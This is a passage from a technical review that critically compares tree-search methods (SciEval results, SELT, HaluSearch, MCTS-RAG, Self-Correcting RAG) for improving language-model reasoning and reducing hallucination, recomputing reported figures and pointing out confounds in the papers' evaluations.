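Decreasing the constant helped slightly on both tasks, but doubling its starting value had a larger effect, improving one and worsening the other. These results are averages over five runs, or ten for the first row. A constant that falls steadily from 0.1 to 0 averages 0.05, and Zheng and colleagues did not test a fixed value of 0.05, so the benefit may come from exploring less overall rather than from exploring less toward the end. The program could score each heuristic by running it, so the result may not carry over to factual questions.

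### The scores on SciEval

Duan and Wang used the benchmark introduced in *SciEval* (2023). It has about 18,000 questions from three scientific fields and tests four kinds of ability, from basic knowledge to research skills. They report results on four subsets, Parts 1 to 4, but don't explain how these differ.

Duan and Wang ran only their own system. For comparison, they copied the GPT-3.5-Turbo results from *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024), which trains a language model and a verifier on solutions found by tree search. The table below also includes that paper's results for GLM4, another Zhipu AI model, which Duan and Wang left out. "Chain of thought" means step-by-step reasoning without a tree, which Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues combined with self-consistency. "Tree of thoughts" is a depth-first search guided by their verifier.

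| Model | Method | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-flash | Duan and Wang's search | 53.3 | 82.70 | 67.70 | 58.72 | 65.60 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Chain of thought | 28.88 | 78.61 | 70.00 | 71.46 | 62.24 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Tree of thoughts | 32.50 | 76.11 | 68.05 | 67.59 | 61.06 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | ReST-MCTS | 29.72 | 78.88 | 69.72 | 70.91 | 62.31 |
| GLM4 | Chain of thought | 52.50 | 85.83 | 80.83 | 78.11 | 74.32 |
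| GLM4 | Tree of thoughts | 60.83 | 87.77 | 84.16 | 79.77 | 78.13 |
| GLM4 | ReST-MCTS | 69.16 | 88.05 | 83.33 | 78.94 | 79.87 |

Duan and Wang conclude from the first four rows that their search outperforms the existing methods. It averaged 3.4 points more than GPT-3.5-Turbo with chain of thought, but the lead comes from Part 1, where it scored 53.3 against 28.88. Over the other three parts, it averaged 69.7 and GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 73.4. The copied scores are consistent with about 360 questions per part. With that many questions, chance could explain the differences on Parts 2 and 3, but not the 24-point lead on Part 1 or the 13-point deficit on Part 4.

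The lead on Part 1 may come from the model rather than the search. With chain of thought, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 28.88 on Part 1 and GLM4 scored 52.50, almost the same as GLM-4-flash with the new search. GLM-4-flash is a lighter model than GLM4, so it could score lower without search. But models from the same family may share training data that helps with this kind of question, and the search may have contributed little or nothing.

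In the copied results, the choice of model also affected scores more than the choice of search method. Replacing GPT-3.5-Turbo with GLM4 raised the chain-of-thought average by 12.1 points, while replacing chain of thought with ReST-MCTS raised the average by 5.6 points for GLM4 and 0.07 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues note that tree search did not improve on chain of thought in some parts. These parts consisted almost entirely of single-choice questions, which often take few reasoning steps, and this leaves little for search to improve.

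Duan and Wang did not run GLM-4-flash without search or with a fixed exploration constant. Their results show how well one model scored with one search procedure, and that it beat an older model on one part of the benchmark. They can't show whether the search helped GLM-4-flash, or whether the shrinking constant or choosing rollouts by length improved the search. The search could have lowered the model's scores on Part 4. Finding out would take four more runs on the same benchmark questions with the same budget: self-consistency, plain MCTS, and the search with each change alone.

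The paper's worked example does not test the changes either. The problem is to find the sum of the interior angles of a hexagon. The program tries three first steps, extends one and gets 720 degrees. The standard formula gives the same answer in one line, (6 − 2) × 180, and no part of the example depends on c changing.

The claim about hallucination has even less support, because Duan and Wang measured only whether answers were correct, and a model can choose the right option after inventing a fact in its reasoning. Measuring hallucination requires a person or program to check the statements in the reasoning against evidence. The tests of HaluSearch, a system that searches when the risk of hallucination seems high, measured factual accuracy with better controls.

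### SELT: steadier values and a different bonus

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELT*, also claim that a new selection rule mitigates hallucination, and they did compare versions of the rule on the same model. SELT has no trained verifier. The language model scores its own answers, so Wu and colleagues wanted a value estimate that relies less on a single score:

value(a) = (2μ + n(a)·Q(a)) / (2 + n(a))

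μ is the average score of all the answers in the tree. The formula treats each branch as if it had already received two average scores. If μ is 0.5 and a new branch gets a score of 0.9, its value is 0.63 instead of 0.9. After 20 visits with the same average, its value would be 0.86. A lucky or unlucky first score therefore has less effect on how often the search visits a branch.

Wu and colleagues also changed the bonus, replacing the parent's visits N with the branch's own:

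bonus(a) = c·√(2·ln n(a) / n(a))

They intended this to favor deeper exploration of the best branch. Visits to a sibling no longer increase a branch's bonus, so a neglected branch does not become more attractive over time. Oddly, a branch with one visit gets no bonus, since ln 1 = 0. With c at its usual value of √2, the bonus is 1.18 after two visits, peaks at 1.21 after three and then declines.

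Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, one branch has had three visits with an average score of 0.6, and its sibling has had one visit with a score of 0.8. The first branch gets 0.62 + 1.21 = 1.83 and the second gets 0.70 + 0 = 0.70. The search picks the first, although the second has scored better and had fewer visits. If the first branch's average stays the same, the search won't return to the second until after thousands of visits, far more than the 100 steps in SELT's searches. Wu and colleagues argue that the new bonus still favors the less visited branch, but this is true only once both branches have had at least three visits. The published formula does not treat a single visit as a special case, though the program may.

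SELT also groups similar answers into at most five clusters, based on the words they contain, with more weight given to rare words. When the model scores a new answer, it uses the highest-scoring answer in each cluster as a reference. Unlike FETCH, SELT does not merge similar nodes, so paraphrases keep their separate branches and bonuses.

Wu and colleagues tested the system with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge. In one setting, each node added a sentence to the reasoning, and in the other, each node revised a whole answer. The table gives accuracy when the program returns the answer at the best leaf of the tree. The single-subject columns refer to the first setting.

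| Selection rule | Algebra | Physics | Chemistry | Average, sentences | Average, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain UCT | 39.0% | 71.6% | 56.0% | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| New value | 53.0% | 78.4% | 54.0% | 61.8% | 66.8% |
| New bonus | 50.0% | 67.6% | 52.0% | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| Both | 49.0% | 77.5% | 63.0% | 63.2% | 59.2% |

The new value estimate raised average accuracy by 6.3 points in both settings, or about 19 more correct answers on some 300 questions. The new bonus alone made almost no difference. Adding the bonus to the new value estimate helped slightly in the first setting but lowered accuracy by almost 8 points in the second, leaving it below plain UCT.

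The comparison isolates the formula better than anything in Duan and Wang's paper, but the new value estimate could have produced its gain in two ways, because it changes both the branches the search explores and the answer it returns. To find the best leaf, the program sets c to zero and follows the branches with the highest values from the root. The gain may come largely from not returning an answer that got one lucky score. Applying the new estimate only to the final choice, on trees built with plain UCT, would separate the two effects. The new bonus affects only the search, and it brought no consistent gain.

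In the complete system, the model chooses between the answer from the best leaf and the best answer among the cluster representatives. With sentence-sized steps and both changes to the rule, the system averaged 64.8%, compared with 60.5% for a single chain of thought, so 100 search steps gained about 13 questions. Wu and colleagues did not compare SELT with a vote over many chains, which would be the natural alternative for that amount of compute.

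With plain UCT and sentence-sized steps, the right answer was among the cluster representatives for 85% of the algebra questions and all of the physics questions. These figures are weak evidence that the search can find the right answer, because five representatives can easily cover all four options of a multiple-choice question.

Wu and colleagues did not measure hallucination separately either, and they acknowledge that errors in the model's self-evaluation could spread through the search. The new value estimate corrects for scores that vary by chance, but not for scores that are consistently wrong. If the model scores a false statement 0.9 every time, each visit moves the branch's value closer to 0.9.

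## HaluSearch: switching tree search on by hallucination risk

HaluSearch offers a more direct test of whether tree search makes answers more factual. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think More, Hallucinate Less*, compared it with simpler methods on the same model, using factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. They cite evidence that models often fail to state facts they have learned, and expected a search to bring out more of those facts. To save time, a trained switch selects which questions need a search and, during a search, which steps need several candidates.

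### A tree of sentences

Each node adds one sentence to the answer. If the question is whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first, one node might add that *Arthur's Magazine* began in 1844, and its child that *First for Women* began in 1989. UCT selects a node, and the model writes ten possible next sentences, then completes the answer five times from each. A scorer rates every completion, and each new node's value is the average of its five ratings. The search ends after 20 simulations, or earlier if it reaches a finished answer with a good enough score. The program then follows the highest values down from the root to get its answer.

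The scorer rates hallucination risk from 1 (none) to 5 (very high), but UCT, the stopping rule and the choice of the final path all favor high values. Cheng and colleagues don't explain where the program reverses the scores, but it presumably does, for example by subtracting each score from 6. Otherwise the search would favor hallucinations and would be unlikely to have beaten the other methods.

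The missing detail affects how much the search explores. Suppose that after the reversal one branch averages 4, and another, visited once, averages 3. With HaluSearch's exploration constant of 0.4, UCT doesn't return to the second branch until the parent has more than 800 visits. If the program also rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, the averages become 0.75 and 0.5, and UCT returns once the parent has five visits. Cheng and colleagues kept the constant at 0.4 throughout, so HaluSearch adapts whether and how widely to search, but not the balance between exploration and exploitation.

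### How the switch learns

The switch is a language model fine-tuned to output 0 or 1, and its training examples include both questions and steps. To label a question, Cheng and colleagues have the model answer it directly. They label the question 0, meaning it needs no search, if the answer is correct, and 1 if it is wrong.

Step labels come from the nodes of earlier search trees and depend on a threshold, γ. A node gets a 1 if its raw value is above γ and a 0 if it is below. With γ = 3, a sentence whose completions averaged 3.6 would get a 1, and one with an average of 2.2 would get a 0. Raising γ therefore makes the switch trigger a wide search less often. Because γ affects only the training labels, changing it means retraining the switch.

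During a search, a label of 1 gives the selected node ten children, and a label of 0 gives it one. In the published algorithm, the model still completes the answer five times from a single child, so a step labeled 0 takes about a tenth as many completions as a step labeled 1.

One of the paper's examples is the question "Were unicorns easily caught in medieval times?" The model writes several candidate sentences. The statement that unicorns were mythical creatures gets a risk score of 1, while a plain "no", which treats them as real animals that were hard to catch, gets a 3. The search extends the sentence that scored 1 with "They were not real animals," and the switch then limits the conclusion to one candidate.

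The training-free gates in SEAG and UAA measure how much the model's samples agree, so they miss errors that the model makes consistently. HaluSearch labels questions by whether the model answers them correctly, so its switch could learn to recognize the kinds of question that produce these errors.

But a search may not correct a wrong direct answer. SimpleQA consists of short, difficult factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Llama3.1-8B answered 3% of them correctly without a search, so a switch that predicted these labels perfectly would send the other 97% to the search. Yet the search raised accuracy only to 8.5%. Labeling a question 1 only when the search had corrected the answer would waste less computation.

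### Accuracy on six sets of questions

Cheng and colleagues tested two models from 2024 on three English and three Chinese benchmarks. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, and HaluEval-QA comes from a hallucination benchmark. The search ran in full, without the switch, with GPT-4 scoring the completions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and method | HaluEval-QA | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA | HalluQA | Chinese SimpleQA | Chinese FactEval |
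|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, direct answer | 35.6 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 29.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, chain of thought | 36.8 | 33.5 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 19.5 | 32.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, self-consistency | 35.0 | 39.0 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 21.0 | 36.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, best-of-20 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 5.5 | 12.6 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MCTS | 45.4 | 47.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, direct answer | 34.0 | 26.5 | 5.5 | 32.0 | 28.5 | 56.0 |
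| Qwen2-7B, chain of thought | 35.6 | 38.0 | 4.5 | 33.5 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, self-consistency | 37.2 | 36.0 | 4.0 | 32.5 | 30.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, best-of-20 | 39.0 | 37.5 | 6.0 | 35.4 | 35.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, MCTS | 43.7 | 45.1 | 12.5 | 43.7 | 36.0 | 70.4 |

MCTS did best in all twelve comparisons. Its average lead over best-of-20 was 4.2 points with Llama and 5.7 points with Qwen2. Best-of-20 alone accounts for about two thirds of MCTS's improvement over direct answers with Llama, and half with Qwen2.

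Several of the leads amount to only a few questions. The percentages are consistent with 200 questions each for TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, which would make Llama's leads over best-of-20 eight and six questions. HaluEval-QA seems to have had 500 questions, which would make the lead there 38 questions.

Two of Qwen2's scores don't fit these question counts. Its HaluEval-QA score of 43.69% would require 218.45 correct answers out of 500, and its TruthfulQA score of 45.07% would require 90.14 out of 200. Some questions may have been dropped from those runs. The HaluEval-QA score is also identical to the HalluQA score, so one may be a copying error. Cheng and colleagues report the same figures in the January 2025 preprint and the published version.

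Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of hallucination, because it counts "I don't know" and an invented fact equally as failures. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, report both accuracy and the share of questions answered wrongly. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA from 3.8% to 3.3%, but it also lowered the share of wrong answers from 77% to 30%. We can't tell from Cheng and colleagues' figures whether a similar change occurred, in either direction.

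### A thousand completions against twenty

With ten children per expansion and five completions for each, one simulation produces 50 completions, which is more than best-of-20 produces in total, and 20 simulations can produce 1,000. The search often only has to finish a partly written answer, and it may stop early, so it doesn't always use 50 times as much compute. But MCTS was still allowed much more compute than best-of-20, and Cheng and colleagues did not test best-of-N with a similar number of completions.

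*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) suggests what so many completions could achieve without tree search. It sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B was right with different ways of choosing among its samples.

| Way of choosing the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, always taking the likeliest token | 22.1% |
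| Most common of 1,000 answers | 23.7% |
| Answer rated highest by a classifier trained on the model's internal states | 25.4% |
| A correct answer whenever the sample contains one | 44.2% |

The extra samples barely improve accuracy with a weak scorer, but would double it with a perfect one. HaluSearch's advantage over best-of-20 could come from giving GPT-4 more answers to choose from, rather than from how the tree directs the search. Running best-of-1,000 with GPT-4 as the scorer would show which explanation is right.

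Cheng and colleagues varied the size of the search on HaluEval-QA. Raising the number of children from 10 to 50, or the number of simulations from 10 to 30, improved accuracy by smaller and smaller amounts. They attribute the leveling off to limits in the model's knowledge and the scorer's accuracy.

### GPT-4 as scorer and judge

In the main comparison, GPT-4 scores completions during the search and grades the final answers, with access to the reference answer only when grading. If it gives high scores to certain factual errors or to vague answers, the search will tend to find completions with those flaws, and GPT-4 may then mark them as correct. This is more likely with a search than with best-of-20 because a search tries more completions.

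The reference answer should prevent many such errors. Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini reference answers, and its grades differed from human grades in only 2 of 300 cases. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that graders based on Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 agreed 98.2% of the time. Both groups graded short answers, such as names and dates. TruthfulQA answers are often explanations, which leave more to the grader's judgment.

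A knowledgeable scorer also makes it harder to tell whether the gains come from the smaller model's own memory. If Llama guesses a different year in each completion and GPT-4 recognizes the right one, the search has used GPT-4's knowledge. Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, lowered Llama's accuracy on HaluEval-QA from 35.6% to 28.2%, so Llama's untrained judgment was not a good substitute for GPT-4's.

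Cheng and colleagues therefore trained scorers from Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. They ran the search on 1,000 HaluEval-QA questions and 500 TruthfulQA questions, then gave GPT-4 the correct answers and had it rate the completions. They trained one version of the scorer on 52,000 ratings to output only a number, and the other on 38,000 examples to write a critique before giving its rating. The next table shows accuracy on questions left out of the training data.

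| Model and scorer | HaluEval-QA | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, GPT-4 | 45.4% | 47.5% | 8.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B, trained scorer | 42.6% | 45.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B, trained scorer with critique | 46.2% | 50.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2-7B, GPT-4 | 43.7% | 45.1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2-7B, trained scorer | 40.4% | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2-7B, trained scorer with critique | 42.8% | 50.5% | 8.5% |

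Most of the gain remains without GPT-4 in the search, which is the paper's best evidence that a small model can guide its own search. On TruthfulQA, the scorers with critiques did better than GPT-4, but GPT-4 gave only a number, without a critique. These scorers had also trained on questions from the same benchmark, and may have learned that its correct answers usually reject a popular belief.

On SimpleQA, which was not in the training data, Qwen2's accuracy fell from 12.5% to 6.5% with the plain scorer, close to the 6.0% of best-of-20. Much of Qwen2's gain there probably depended on GPT-4's factual knowledge. Scoring and judging are also not fully separate, because the scorers were trained on GPT-4's ratings and GPT-4 still graded the final answers.

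### What the switch saves

Cheng and colleagues tested the switch on HaluEval-QA with trained scorers. With γ = 0, every question got a full search, and Llama answered 42.6% correctly in an average of 53.3 seconds. With γ = 5, the highest threshold, accuracy fell to 37.6% and the average time to 25.4 seconds. They describe this as a good balance between accuracy and efficiency.

Llama scored 35.6% without search. The full search raised this by 7 points and the search with γ = 5 raised it by 2, so switching cut the time by about half but lost more than two thirds of the improvement. Best-of-20, with GPT-4 as its scorer, reached 37.8%.

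A useful switch should at least beat searching a random share of the questions. If a direct answer takes one second, searching a random 47% of the questions would also average 25.4 seconds, with an expected accuracy of 38.9%, which is 1.3 points higher than the switch's. The switch would beat random selection only if a direct answer took more than about 14 seconds, which is unlikely for a model of this size. The 1.3-point difference is about six questions out of 500, so the switch was not necessarily worse than chance, but this result doesn't show that it picked out the questions where a search helps.

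The threshold of 5 may be an unusually bad setting, because no average on a scale from 1 to 5 can exceed 5. Taken literally, the labeling rule would give every step a 0. The search would then generate one candidate at a time and barely branch.

*Incentivizing Dual Process Thinking for Efficient Large Language Model Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same first authors, moves the switch into the model. The model marks each part of a single chain of reasoning as fast or slow thinking. Reinforcement learning rewards more fast thinking on problems that the model usually solves and more slow thinking on the rest. A 7B model trained this way used 65% fewer tokens on MATH-500, while its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 91.6%. The tests covered only mathematics, so they don't show whether such a switch can detect questions on which the model is likely to invent facts.

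### Facts that a search can and cannot recover

Search can help when the model has learned a fact but rarely states it. In *Inside-Out*, however, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56% of the questions, averaged over three models. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues then added the correct answer to the samples by hand. For 9% of the questions, the classifier trained on the model's internal states ranked it above every wrong answer, so the model seems to have stored these facts even though sampling never produced them. HaluSearch's scorer has the same limit, since it can only choose among sentences that the model writes.

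If the model never learned the fact, no amount of sampling or rereading its own text can supply it. Zhao and colleagues prove this with the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory. Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model and R the answer it finally gives. Then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

where I measures how much information one quantity carries about another. The inequality holds for any method that only queries the fixed model, however many queries it makes. If there are m equally likely answers, it follows that

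accuracy ≤ (I(A; M) + ln 2) / ln m

If there are 1,000 possible answers and the model has no information about which is right, accuracy is at most 10%, though a random guess would be right only 0.1% of the time. A search scored by GPT-4 can exceed the limit set by the smaller model because GPT-4 adds information. That fits the drop in Qwen2's SimpleQA score when the trained scorer replaced GPT-4.

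Later experiments test the idea behind HaluSearch on newer models, but without tree search. Zhao and colleagues gave 14 reasoning models more computation on factual questions, with no outside sources. Accuracy rarely kept improving, and in several models wrong answers became more common because the models attempted questions they had previously declined. In one example, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure" of a wrong date. A tree search could abandon a chain like this early, provided its scorer didn't make the same mistake.

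Some reasoning helps if the model knows enough. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% to 41.4%, whereas Qwen3-8B gained nothing. Calderon and colleagues can explain the difference. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article text before it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. In the Gemma3 family, the share of facts that a model could not produce in any form fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

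In models trained to reason, thinking before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of those not stored. A search therefore has more to recover in a large model than in the 7B and 8B models that Cheng and colleagues used. But a large model already recovers many of these facts by reasoning in a single chain, so a tree search would have to improve on that. Training may also reduce the need for search. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning improves their recall.

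The closest later test of scoring individual statements is *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 100 chains of reasoning per question from Gemini-2.5-Flash and checked the facts stated in each. On SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, 41.4% of chains with only true facts ended in the right answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. Part of the gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between chains for the same question. This supports HaluSearch's premise that a false sentence makes a wrong answer more likely.

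The possible gain from acting on it was modest. In a simulation that kept only chains with at least one stated fact and no false ones, expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3%. Keeping every chain that stated facts, whether true or false, gave 30.2%, so checking their truth added about one point. That check required a second call to Gemini to verify each fact with a web search.

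## Evidence and earlier branches as feedback: MCTS-RAG, Self-Correcting RAG and PRISM-MCTS

A fact that the model never learned has to come from outside it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program looks up documents and adds their text to the prompt. MCTS-RAG makes the lookup one of the moves in a search tree, and Self-Correcting RAG also scores answers by how well the documents support them. PRISM-MCTS gives the model notes on steps that scored well or badly in earlier branches. All three keep the exploration constant fixed and change what the model reads or how the program scores its answers. These changes may matter more on factual questions than a better selection rule, since LPC-MCTS gained only about half a point on such questions from changing its visit counts at inference.

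### Retrieval as a move in the tree

*MCTS-RAG* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extends rStar, an earlier MCTS system that relies only on knowledge stored in the model's parameters. At each node, the model can answer directly, write one quick reasoning step or split the question into sub-questions. Two more actions add a lookup to either the reasoning step or the sub-questions. A sixth action summarizes the findings along the path so far.

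To retrieve documents, the model writes a search query, judges whether the results are relevant and consistent, and includes a summary of them in its next step. Retrieval therefore happens during expansion, and different branches can use different documents. Hu and colleagues write that retrieved text also helps to evaluate nodes, but they give no formula for a node's reward.

UCT chooses between branches using a constant C, whose value the paper does not state. The value may hardly matter, because the main experiments used only four rollouts per question. If all six actions are available at the root and each rollout is one simulation, the search can't try every action even once, so C would have no influence on the first step.

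The program chooses the final answer by weighted vote. It multiplies the rewards along each path, adds the products for all paths that reach the same answer, and returns the answer with the highest total. A path of three steps with rewards of 0.8 each counts for 0.51, and a path of five such steps counts for 0.33. Longer paths thus have less influence, whereas in SEAG's stopping rule they have more.

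### What retrieval added and what the tree added

The March 2025 preprint reports tests on three benchmarks. GPQA has science questions, ComplexWebQA has questions that take several steps to answer from web pages, and FoolMeTwice has claims to judge as true or false, so guessing scores about 50%. The table gives accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B. Search-o1 retrieves documents within a single chain of reasoning.

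| Method | ComplexWebQA | GPQA | FoolMeTwice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain, no retrieval | 34.7% | 35.0% | 57.3% |
| Single chain, one retrieval | 44.2% | 40.6% | 58.4% |
| Search-o1 | 49.5% | 54.5% | 64.4% |
| MCTS-RAG without retrieval actions | 55.5% | 32.3% | 50.4% |
| MCTS-RAG, ablation run | 56.7% | 53.2% | 66.5% |
| MCTS-RAG, main run | 61.4% | 64.6% | 68.3% |

On ComplexWebQA, tree search without retrieval beat the single chain by 21 points, and the retrieval actions added about one more. On GPQA, the search alone scored slightly below the single chain, and the retrieval actions added 21 points. Most of that gain came from looking something up before a reasoning step. GPQA accuracy was 36.3% without this action and 44.1% without the lookups for sub-questions.

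It is harder to tell whether a tree uses documents better than a single chain does. The last two rows seem to describe the same system with the same settings, yet they differ by 11 points on GPQA, and Hu and colleagues do not explain why. The main run beats Search-o1 by 10 points on that benchmark, while the ablation run scores about one point below it. Most of the percentages are consistent with test sets of about 100 questions, so chance could account for part of the difference. MCTS-RAG also uses more compute, because it explores several paths while Search-o1 follows one. A vote over several Search-o1 chains would be a fairer baseline.

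With 16 rollouts, Qwen2.5-7B reached a surprisingly high 84.3% on GPQA, while GPT-4o with retrieval scored 54.9%. More search may explain the gap, but part of the material retrieved for GPQA came from Bing, whose results can include pages that discuss the benchmark's questions. Hu and colleagues do not mention filtering out such pages, and each additional rollout is another chance to retrieve one.

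The MCTS-RAG paper also describes three kinds of error behind wrong answers, but doesn't say how often each occurred. In an amplification error, a mistake in an early retrieval carries over into later steps and comes to dominate the final answer. In factual confusion, the model misreads a relevant document. When asked who was US president at the first Moon landing, it found Kennedy's 1962 speech and Nixon's call to the astronauts, and answered Kennedy. In information overload, the retrieved information draws the model away from the question. When asked for the capital of the country with the longest coastline, it read about Canada's coast and answered "202,080 km".

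### Rewarding answers that the documents support

A search could limit such errors by checking each answer against the documents. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting RAG*, do this with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first supports the second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. The search splits an answer into sentences and compares each with every retrieved passage:

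score = 1.0·P(entailment) − 0.2·P(neither) − 2.0·P(contradiction)

Each sentence's score is its highest across all the passages, and the reward is the average of these scores. A sentence with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 scores 0.92. One that isn't mentioned in any passage scores about −0.2.

Because the formula keeps the highest score, an irrelevant passage can cancel most of the penalty for a contradiction. If one passage contradicts a sentence and another is unrelated to it, they score about −2 and −0.2, and the formula keeps −0.2. The program may not follow the formula exactly, since a false date in one of the paper's examples gets −1 even though an unrelated passage is also present. Xu and colleagues also report that a smaller penalty led to more hallucinated content, so the penalty must have had some effect.

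At each step, the model either continues the answer or fetches more text. The decision to fetch depends on how uncertain the partial answer is, but the paper gives neither a measure of uncertainty nor a threshold. In the paper's description, the extra retrieval also reuses the current query, so it could return much the same passages.

Self-Correcting RAG uses the evidence in two places, during expansion and in the reward. Its exploration constant stays at 1.4, close to the √2 that Auer and colleagues derived for payoffs between 0 and 1. Its rewards can range from −2 to 1, so under the same theory the constant would be three times as large.

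### A wrong document and 24 simulations

This example adapts a question from Hu and colleagues: who wrote the novel behind the film released in 1994 that won the Oscar for Best Picture? The film is *Forrest Gump*, which received the award in 1995, and the novelist is Winston Groom. *Schindler's List*, a 1993 film based on a novel by Thomas Keneally, won the award at the 1994 ceremony.

Suppose the search has two branches. In branch A, the model finds a list of winners arranged by year of ceremony, takes *Schindler's List* as the 1994 film and looks up its author. In branch B, it finds an article about *Forrest Gump* that mentions several Oscars but does not name Best Picture. Each answer has two sentences, one about the film and one about the author. The scores in the table are invented and use the scale above. The constant is 1.4, and the search runs 24 simulations, the number used in Self-Correcting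 RAG's main experiments.

| Situation | Branch | Film sentence | Author sentence | Average | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the list | A, Keneally | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 17 |
| With the list | B, Groom | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 7 |
| Without the list | A, Keneally | −0.20 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 10 |
| Without the list | B, Groom | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 14 |

Without the list, nothing supports the claim about *Schindler's List*, and the search favors the right branch. Adding the list raises that claim's score by 1.12 and the wrong branch's average by 0.56, so UCT sends most of the visits to the wrong branch. Everything on the list is true, but it answers a slightly different question. The NLI model compares sentences with passages and doesn't check whether a passage fits the question.

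A larger exploration constant would not correct this, because branch B would get more visits but its average would stay at 0.52. Fetching more text might not help either. If another document said that *Schindler's List* came out in 1993, the film sentence would still keep the 0.92 it got from the list. A vote like the one in MCTS-RAG would make the problem worse, since every visit can add another candidate answer. If each visit in the first situation produced one candidate, with the sentence scores as step rewards, Keneally would receive 95% of the total.

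### Faithful and true

An answer is faithful if the documents support it, and true if it matches the facts. The term "hallucination" covers failures of both kinds. Branch A's answer is faithful to its documents but wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their check does not test whether the retrieved text is accurate, so the system may reproduce errors and biases in its sources.

Incomplete documents have a similar effect. In one of the paper's success cases, the question is whether Eric Schmidt or Larry Page was chief executive of Google for longer. The documents give 2001 to 2011 for Schmidt and 2011 to 2015 for Page, so the search rewards the conclusion that Page served four years. That figure is too low because Page had also led the company until 2001, but the final answer, Schmidt, is still correct.

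An answer can also be correct without being faithful to the retrieved evidence. In another case, the question is which of two magazines came first, *The American Conservative* (2002) or *The Weekly Standard* (1995). Plain RAG retrieved three passages about the first magazine and none with a date for the second. The model incorrectly dated *The Weekly Standard* to the 1950s but still correctly named it as the older magazine.

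A reasoning step can be false even when the retrieved documents support it and the final answer is correct. Hu and colleagues present a chemistry question as a case where reasoning prevents hallucination. It asks how many products form when 3-methylpent-1-ene, in an equal mixture of its two mirror-image forms, is treated with a catalyst that recombines molecules at their double bonds. According to a retrieved text, four products form when two molecules join and two more form when single molecules close into rings, and the model answers six. Six is correct, but closing a ring this way requires two double bonds and this molecule has only one, so all six products come from joining two molecules. An NLI reward would be high for the false sentence because the text supports it, and a grader who checked only the number would mark the answer correct.

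### More faithful answers, fewer extra correct ones

Before the search begins, Self-Correcting RAG also changes which passages the model reads. It groups passages with similar meanings, takes at most one from each group and looks for the most useful combination that fits into 1,500 tokens. The grouping resembles the merging in FETCH, but it applies to documents rather than reasoning steps. Xu and colleagues tested the selection and the search separately with Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives averages over six question sets. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer.

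| Version | Exact match | Claims the passages support | Statements that contradict the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 25.8% | 52% | 15% |
| + passage selection | 34.5% | 58% | 13% |
| + tree search | 31.2% | 82% | 6% |
| + both | 37.1% | 85% | 4% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from passage selection, which raised exact match by 8.7 points by itself. Adding the search raised it by another 2.6. The search contributed more to faithfulness, adding 27 points to the share of supported claims after selection had added 6.

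The faithfulness figures probably overstate the benefit of the search. Xu and colleagues define these metrics using RoBERTa-large-mnli, the same NLI model that supplies the reward. As with GPT-4 in HaluSearch, the evaluation would miss any errors that the scorer also misses. A different NLI model or human graders would give a more independent measure. The improvement in exact match, which does not depend on the NLI model, was much smaller.

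The passages fully supported 88% of the complete system's answers, but only 37% matched the reference exactly. Exact match rejects many correct answers that are worded differently. The system averaged 45.8 on F1, which gives partial credit for shared words.

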